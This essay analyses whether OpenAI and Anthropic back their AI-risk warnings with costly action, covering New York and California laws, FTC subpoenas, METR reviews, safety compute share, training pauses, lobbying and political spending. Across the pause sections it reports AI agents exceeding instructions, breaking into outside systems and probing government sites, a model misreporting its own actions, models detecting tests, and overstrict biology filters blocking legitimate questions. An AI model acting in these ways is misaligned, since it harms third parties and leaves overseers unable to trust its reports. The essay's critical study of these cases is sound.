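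New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires frameworks from large developers and forbids false or misleading statements, including by smaller frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. The original act capped these penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

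Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, while its older framework also describes practices that go further than the law requires. If regulators can enforce only the compliance document, the companies can still weaken their more ambitious promises without a fine, though they would have to avoid misleading the public about the changes.

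Companies may also say less about danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the safest response to a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is to avoid the subject. The law's good-faith exemption should make companies less likely to do this, but a cautious lawyer may still advise them to.

### The FTC and the November lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

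The commission could therefore compare what the companies told customers with what their staff wrote internally, much as Supran and Oreskes did with ExxonMobil. It can also demand documents that a company would rather not release. But a subpoena does not mean the commission has found wrongdoing, and much of what it learns may stay confidential.

On 12 November, several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

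If opponents can use a company's warnings against it in court, each new warning carries more legal risk and is therefore better evidence that the speaker means it. The lawsuit did not stop Amodei from publishing another essay on the dangers later that month. Other executives may be more cautious, and then the public would hear less from the people who know the most about unreleased models. But silence does not fully protect a company, since the nonprofits also sued Meta, which rarely warns of extreme risk.

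### Outside reviewers

Someone with access to a company's private evidence can check claims that the public cannot. Anthropic's first risk report under its new policy, published in February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic asked the evaluation group METR to review this argument and gave it non-public material. In May METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Even so, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very little risk.

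METR was criticising the argument, not saying that the model was dangerous. In March it had reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether the same model might sabotage the company's work or cause harm in other ways. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it called some of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in that conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

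Anthropic's policy did not yet require an outside review of its models, so the company volunteered for criticism that METR was free to publish. That is better evidence of good faith than a review the company wrote itself. But both reviews came after Anthropic released the model, and METR had no power to withdraw it. Anthropic's chief executive and the employee responsible for its scaling policy normally make the final decision about risk.

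Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. It must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish its concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it. The policy requires a review only when a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic mostly decides whether both conditions hold. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, and urged it to do so next time.

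Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could reveal more. A reviewer who receives a finished report relies mainly on evidence its writers selected. An evaluator inside the company could see a failed test before the model's release or learn that staff had objected to a decision. The public would benefit only if evaluators could publish such findings without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators might also need the power to delay a release in order to prevent a broken promise rather than only expose it.

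Voluntary access also leaves out companies that don't want to be examined. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents that developers use internally. None of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index took part. METR told readers whether any information it had withheld was important to its conclusions, which makes a redacted report easier to trust.

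## What have companies spent or given up for safety?

Computing power is expensive, unlike publishing a framework, and every research team wants more of it. A chip running a safety experiment cannot train a better model at the same time. The share of a developer's research computing power that goes to safety work, called the safety compute share, is therefore an obvious sign of its priorities, but it is easy to misread.

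### Anthropic's 6%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic said it wanted the public to be able to follow the pace of development inside AI companies. Among other things, it measured how it divided its computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% in the part of the research that AI itself carried out.

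Safety work here includes alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests of models' behaviour, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. If a team teaches a model to admit when it doesn't know something, for example, the model becomes more honest and customers will pay more for it. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served both aims equally, and therefore called its figures conservative.

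A stricter rule would probably produce a lower figure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their computing, and would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability work, however much it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, favor a strict rule because they would rather count some harmless research as capability work than let a company advance its models' capabilities under another label. But both proposals are meant to limit AI progress. Anthropic's rule, which gives some credit for research that mainly serves safety, may be a better guide to what a company cares about.

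According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that computing figures can also understate safety research that relies on people. Ten researchers who spend a week reading records of a model's behaviour may use less computing than one automated experiment uses in an hour. Safety research also tends to need far less computing than training a large new model. If Anthropic published safety's share of its researchers' time, it could be well above 6%. Safety's higher share of AI-run research might have a similar cause, if large training runs make up less of the work that AI agents do.

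The sample covers only one week, and a big training run starting that week would have lowered the share. Anthropic also chose the week and did the count itself, though it has promised to admit outside evaluators who are supposed to monitor figures like these.

### Who gets the next chip?

Even an accurate average doesn't show what a company does with additional money. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models, three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Suppose a company's research computing also triples, from 100 units to 300, and safety had 6 of the first 100. If safety gets none of the 200 new units, its share falls to 2% even though nobody has cut its budget. If it gets 12, its share stays at 6% and safety researchers have three times as much computing.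 If it gets 40, its share rises to about 15%.

In these three cases, safety gets 0%, 6% or 20% of the new units. This share is better evidence of the company's current choices than the average is, but it can't be calculated from one week's figures. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, so outsiders should eventually be able to calculate the share if Anthropic also discloses how much its total computing has grown.

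Two companies that give safety research the same share of their computing can still have different priorities. At one, safety researchers may already have all the computing they can use. At the other, they may have asked for twice as much and been refused because a product team wanted it too. The second company had to choose between safety and the product, and it chose the product. Records of refused requests would therefore be better evidence of priorities than the share.

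### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research, pledging 20% of what it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people.

The promised computing was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. If the total had tripled each year, that share would have been about 2% after two years. Like any announced budget, the promise cost OpenAI nothing at first, but it could immediately help the company recruit researchers worried about safety.

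Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. They also said OpenAI had never made clear whether the 20% meant an equal part each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

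OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so the defence that it still had until 2027 to deliver would be hard to accept. The refused requests are stronger evidence of its priorities, because they suggest that other teams often got chips that safety researchers also wanted. However, Fortune's sources were anonymous. OpenAI also had safety researchers elsewhere in the company, so its total spending on safety was higher than the team's.

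Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI promised three times as much. Anthropic's figure is a share of research computing in one week, whereas OpenAI's was a share of all the computing it had secured by a certain date, including computing for customers. Dean and Larsen illustrate the difference with an invented company's accounts, in which research that does little for capabilities takes 4% of all the company's computing but about 6% of its research computing.

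In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that new systems for monitoring its models would use about 20% as much computing as the work they monitored. This is spending on safety, but the 20% isn't safety's share of OpenAI's total computing, because much of the company's research falls outside the monitoring.

Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures, though it admits that no standard method exists. OpenAI's next large disclosure, in November, was a set of scores showing how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* praised the company for giving competitors a clearer idea of its progress. The scores help outsiders see how fast OpenAI is moving but not how it divides its computing. Comparing Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI with Anthropic would require figures counted by the same rules over the same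 period.

### OpenAI's August pause

A safety compute share describes routine spending. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed things they had planned to do. Four tests help in judging these sacrifices:

- how much did it cost?
- could outsiders verify it?
- how soon did the company reverse it?
- would an incident, a weak product or political pressure explain it as well?

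The last test matters because an indifferent company might have done the same.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: that summer's security incident, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

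This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, so OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of that promise when doing so was inconvenient. But it did not stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued under stricter security, and so did research on products for customers.

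OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the incident had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, so even the higher estimate is about five hours' revenue. The delay to research may have cost far more. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI therefore put off much of the commercial cost, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

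OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing expense. It adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models OpenAI is training and testing. Staff are also expected to stop any activity that triggers the most serious kind of alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules could slow research for years, but OpenAI can relax them at any time.

Outsiders could not check much of this. When OpenAI announced the new safeguards, it had not yet published its full technical account of the incident, and Forlini wrote that without that account it was hard to say whether the safeguards were adequate.

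A company indifferent to safety might also have paused. After its agents broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI had to repair its security, if only to avoid lawsuits and another embarrassment. It told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but its post lists the incident first among the reasons for urgency. Politicians were also paying attention. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) put Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action in the same headline as the slowdown.

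These explanations fit the two-week pause better than the hold on the largest run. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before it went ahead with that run, and it did not need such evidence just to repair its security. It also said it was giving priority to safety and alignment research when choosing which work to move first to its newly secured systems. This would be a small example of a company giving safety researchers computing power first, though only OpenAI can confirm that it did.

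### A wider halt and a cancelled model

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in late September, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had disclosed further cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

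This was a larger sacrifice than the August pause, because it covered all of the most advanced models and had no fixed end. But OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident enough. The public also didn't know how serious the problem was. OpenAI and Anthropic were working with safety researchers to investigate tens of thousands of incidents, and had not disclosed many of them, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which summarised an Axios story. If the undisclosed incidents were bad enough, even a company concerned only with profit would have stopped.

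On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont called this a delay, but The Wall Street Journal described it as a cancellation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The model could complete difficult tasks without help more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was not always honest with users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

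OpenAI gave up some weeks of revenue from a more capable model, though it could still sell earlier models. One would also expect this decision from a company protecting its product. Businesses that let an AI agent work unsupervised need to know what it did, so a model that misreports its actions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to finish a hard task. OpenAI could have made its decision because it expected customers to dislike the model, without considering catastrophe.

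The timing was convenient too. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI could hardly have postponed these events, but the attention they drew meant it gained more from appearing careful. Because OpenAI never released the model to the public, few outsiders could check how badly it had behaved.

### The share sale and Anthropic's tests

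Altman's decision earlier that month not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is the easiest sacrifice to verify, since anyone can check whether a company is listed. It is also among the least convincing, because OpenAI could still raise money privately and was already planning to list in 2027.

OpenAI's results gave it another reason to delay going public. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue grew by 18%, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, Liu reports. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed, and going public in the same season as a larger, faster-growing rival would invite comparison. Altman may have been sincere about the pressure that shareholders would put on safety, but he had good commercial reasons to delay either way.

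In August, Anthropic also paused some hacking tests and high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. It resumed most of the training after improving its monitoring and better isolating its tests, according to Report. In October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic (2026) announced this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described the impact of the models' actions on real websites as minimal.

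The October suspension probably cost Anthropic little revenue, because it restricted tests rather than sales. It may have hindered some safety research. Tests without the real internet are less realistic, so researchers may learn less from them about how a model will behave once customers give it access. Anthropic was also weeks away from its share sale and had strong reason to prevent another incident. The suspension was sensible, but most companies in its position would have done the same.

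| What the company gave up | Likely cost | Could outsiders verify it? | How soon did it end? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some training for two weeks (OpenAI, August) | Moderate | Barely | After two weeks | Security repairs after an incident |
| Its largest planned training run (OpenAI, August) | Possibly large | Barely | Still on hold on 18 August | Disappointing results from smaller runs |
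| Training of its most advanced models (OpenAI, September) | Possibly large | Barely | OpenAI set a condition but no date | Incidents and political pressure |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Some weeks of sales | Partly | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November | A model that customers could not trust |
| A share sale in 2026 (OpenAI, September) | Small while private money was available | Yes | OpenAI was planning to list in 2027 | Large losses and a stronger rival |
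| Live internet access in evaluations (Anthropic, October) | Little revenue | Barely | Still suspended when Anthropic reported it | Incidents and a coming share sale |

The hold on OpenAI's largest run is probably the table's best evidence of concern, because it put future products at risk and went beyond repairing the company's security. But the hold is hard to verify.

### What sceptics said, and how the companies replied

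Liu reports that online commenters on the August pause asked how anyone outside OpenAI could know that the company had met its own safety conditions. Some thought the pause was fashionable marketing. Others suspected that laboratories would start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a case from a sincere pause, because in both cases the company stops work and cites evidence that only its staff have seen.

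The suspicion about failed runs applies less well to the largest run, which OpenAI described as planned, not yet started, although results from smaller runs might have discouraged the company. Halting also risked OpenAI's reputation with investors, who were already worried that it was falling behind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* conveyed the commercial danger in its headline.

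In an interview with TIME quoted by Forkast, Altman responded that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". This is also a claim about priorities and needs the same scrutiny as the others. Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told TIME that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Her remark is more useful because it describes a disruption that investigators could in principle check. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the pause as a step towards tools for coordinating slower development among companies and countries.

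Amodei had a similar argument with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, over Anthropic's record. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin listed evidence that the company was putting growth first, including deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy use of its own computing to speed up AI research. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions: Anthropic had delayed Mythos, filtered biology questions so strictly that it blocked some legitimate ones, and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also recently made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

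Amodei pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these. That is always possible, so a list of sacrifices persuades few people who don't already trust the company. thezvi accepted that Anthropic had given up a good deal through these decisions, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. The two lists can both be accurate, because a company that wants to be careful and to stay in the lead will make real sacrifices for safety while spending far more on growth.

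### What happened afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to tell users about obstacles, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

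OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, which was less aligned than its predecessor, and then released a model that was roughly as aligned as that predecessor and more capable. This supports Jain's claim that OpenAI has a bar, but the bar seems to have stayed about the same while the models became more powerful. After the cancellation, OpenAI also waited at most about two months before it had a better model to sell.

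OpenAI's November scores suggest that it already had an even stronger internal model. The August pause could still have been sincere, because it applied to a later stage of training than the one the scores measure. But the scores show how much progress a developer can still make when it pauses only some kinds of training.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that an outside assessment by METR found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR did some of this work in the same weeks that Amodei was calling for a slowdown, though he had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. Anthropic had also written in September that it would expect its measurements, including the one for computing, to change if developers coordinated. So the 6% is safety's share while Anthropic is racing, and the company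 implies that it would choose differently if its rivals slowed down too.

Anthropic invited METR to interview researchers and see results from unreleased models, but then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers when missing material had mattered to them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would also have shown other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and here safety and Anthropic's commercial interest both favored the cuts.

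## Do companies ask lawmakers and rivals for what their warnings imply?

A company that fears a catastrophe but won't slow down alone can ask governments to restrain all developers. If it believes its warnings, it should support rules that bind it too, including some that burden it more than its rivals. Supporting only rules that it already follows, or that mainly hurt other companies, is weak evidence that it believes its warnings, because a company indifferent to the risk would do the same.

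Opposing a bill doesn't prove that a company is indifferent to the risks either, since a worried company may think the bill would do no good. It helps to look at what the company asked for instead.

### The charge that safety rules shut out competitors

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. On this view, Anthropic frightens lawmakers into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Daily Sabah noted that Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. His main concern is open models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2025 he told Senator Chris Murphy that companies were scaring people so that governments would regulate such models out of existence.

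In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin and judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. This is better evidence against the charge of fear-mongering than against the charge of seeking an advantage, since sincere people can also favour rules that help their company.

Sacks's economic argument is sound but incomplete. Audits, safety tests and lawyers cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If they cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 2%, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

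But most of the bills in question exempt start-ups through cost or revenue thresholds, and a company that wanted to drive out start-ups would ask for lower ones. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's own proposal would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

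A weaker version of the charge still holds. A developer just above the threshold still pays a hundred times the share of revenue that the giant pays. Start-ups that build on another company's open model would also suffer if new rules led that company to stop releasing it. Some Senate staff thought Anthropic's position on a bill in July 2026 would burden start-ups with paperwork, according to the research digest MINT Research.

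### What the companies told lawmakers before 2026

On 16 May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. TIME based this on a white paper that OpenAI had sent the officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The high-risk label would have brought strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Parliament's version of the act did not apply that label to all general-purpose models.

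The two positions are compatible, since GPT-3 was fairly harmless and someone could sincerely want licences for much stronger models. But OpenAI asked for strict rules on future models and light rules on the kind it already sold. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, and took this back within days.

SB 1047 was a harder test because it would soon have bound the companies. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let California's attorney general sue them. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. He argued that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that such rules should come from Congress. Two former OpenAI researchers, William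 Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for amendments to hold companies responsible mainly after a catastrophe and give California less power to enforce safety standards beforehand. Lawmakers accepted several of its requests. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. So Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI did, but only after lawmakers had removed some of the provisions that would have constrained it most. Musk, whose company xAI would also have come under the bill, publicly backed it before Newsom vetoed it. That counts in his favour, despite xAI's poor safety record.

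Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements instead. Amodei later listed supporting SB 53 among the decisions that had hurt Anthropic in some way, according to thezvi. Complying probably took little extra work, because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. The political harm may have been greater, given that Sacks attacked the company a few weeks after Newsom signed.

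OpenAI mainly argued throughout that AI rules should be federal. Companies can fairly complain if fifty states write different laws, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. But Congress still has not passed a federal AI law, so a company that opposes state laws while it waits for one is opposing the only binding American rules available.

### Anthropic and the federal bills of 2026

In a July 2026 post announcing a political donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Nine days later, it emerged that Anthropic had objected to a Senate bill that included a similar power. The draft, by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would have required companies to manage the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and would have let the government go to court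 to block models that broke the rules. MINT Research reports that Anthropic preferred public disclosure of risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions. A spokesperson said the company wanted to strengthen how the bill dealt with catastrophic risk. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell had her own objections, and the bill stalled.

By autumn Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping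 its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

The word "imminent" fits badly with Anthropic's warnings. In February the company had said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A government with less access to the model would struggle to prove to a judge that a disaster was close, and if a model escaped control, the proof might come too late.

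The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including parts of California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", and more than other developers had offered. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced that summer, because Anthropic's draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and a narrower power to shut models down. He preferred the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information.

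Zvi concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared a government that would enforce rules against it more than one that couldn't enforce rules against anyone. In the same post, Bullock suggested more charitably that a company might want to limit enforcement powers because it feared a hostile president would abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a company protecting its revenue from regulators would have asked for much the same limits.

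Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Zvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that ideas like those in Amodei's September essay on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Cimino also promised to revise the section on state laws. In late November, Amodei did propose legislation to limit the speed of development, which supports Cimino's explanation. But Amodei asked for much more in the public essay than Anthropic did in the private draft, and outsiders know this only because someone leaked the draft.

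In the summer, OpenAI argued that a federal evaluator should have no power to block a model's release. Anthropic therefore asked Congress for more than OpenAI did, though for less than some members were already proposing.

Anthropic's support for export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei also counts in its favour, is weaker evidence. Those controls mainly hurt Chinese competitors, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support them even if it did not fear AI.

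### Political money

Two political networks spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light federal regulation of AI, while Public First wants stricter rules. The table separates gifts from companies and gifts from individuals, which press reports often combine.

| Donor | Recipient | Given or promised | Could it pay for election campaigns? |
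|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Donors tied to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $100 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | Yes |

The sums for Leading the Future come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), which adds that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group. OpenAI says it is independent of the group. Andreessen Horowitz owns a stake in OpenAI but also in many start-ups that would like lighter rules, so its money is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Brockman's gift is stronger evidence of his own priorities. In 2018 he wrote to his co-founders that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, yet his money went to a group that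 attacked the author of New York's AI safety law.

That author, Alex Bores, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, half of what he had planned to give, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of OpenAI's staff evidently disagreed with its president about regulation.

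Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First, in February, was less political than it looked. Anthropic wrote at the time that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that it was not trying to hold back smaller developers. News reports assumed the money would help elect candidates. In April, after a journalist asked whether the gift was legal for a government contractor, Anthropic disclosed that it had barred Public First from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding had made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was, and that neither organisation had corrected it. Anthropic stated the restriction openly when it gave another $20 million in July.

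The restricted money could still help with elections indirectly. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a nonprofit of this kind to spend less than half its money on campaigns, so a large gift for public education lets the group spend more of other donors' money on campaigning. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, most of it from other donors, since Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the total).

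After the election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Voters elected 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress and 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled in early November. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

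These sums were small for the donors. Anthropic earned $40 million in about eight hours at its second-quarter rate, and Brockman's gift was less than 0.1% of his stake in OpenAI. Which side a donor supported is therefore better evidence of their priorities than how much they gave. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million, but that total combines money from donors who were trying to defeat one another.

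### Who chooses the auditors?

Both companies now say that independent experts should examine their models. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US agency that tests some developers' models (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), has pointed out that the companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors. A company risks much less by agreeing to an audit on those terms than by agreeing to one it can't control.

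Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

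Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm it has run a joint business group with since December 2025. Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

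OpenAI chose more independent assessors, signing agreements on 16 November with the specialist groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thought the access fell short of what Altman had promised in September. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn believed they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

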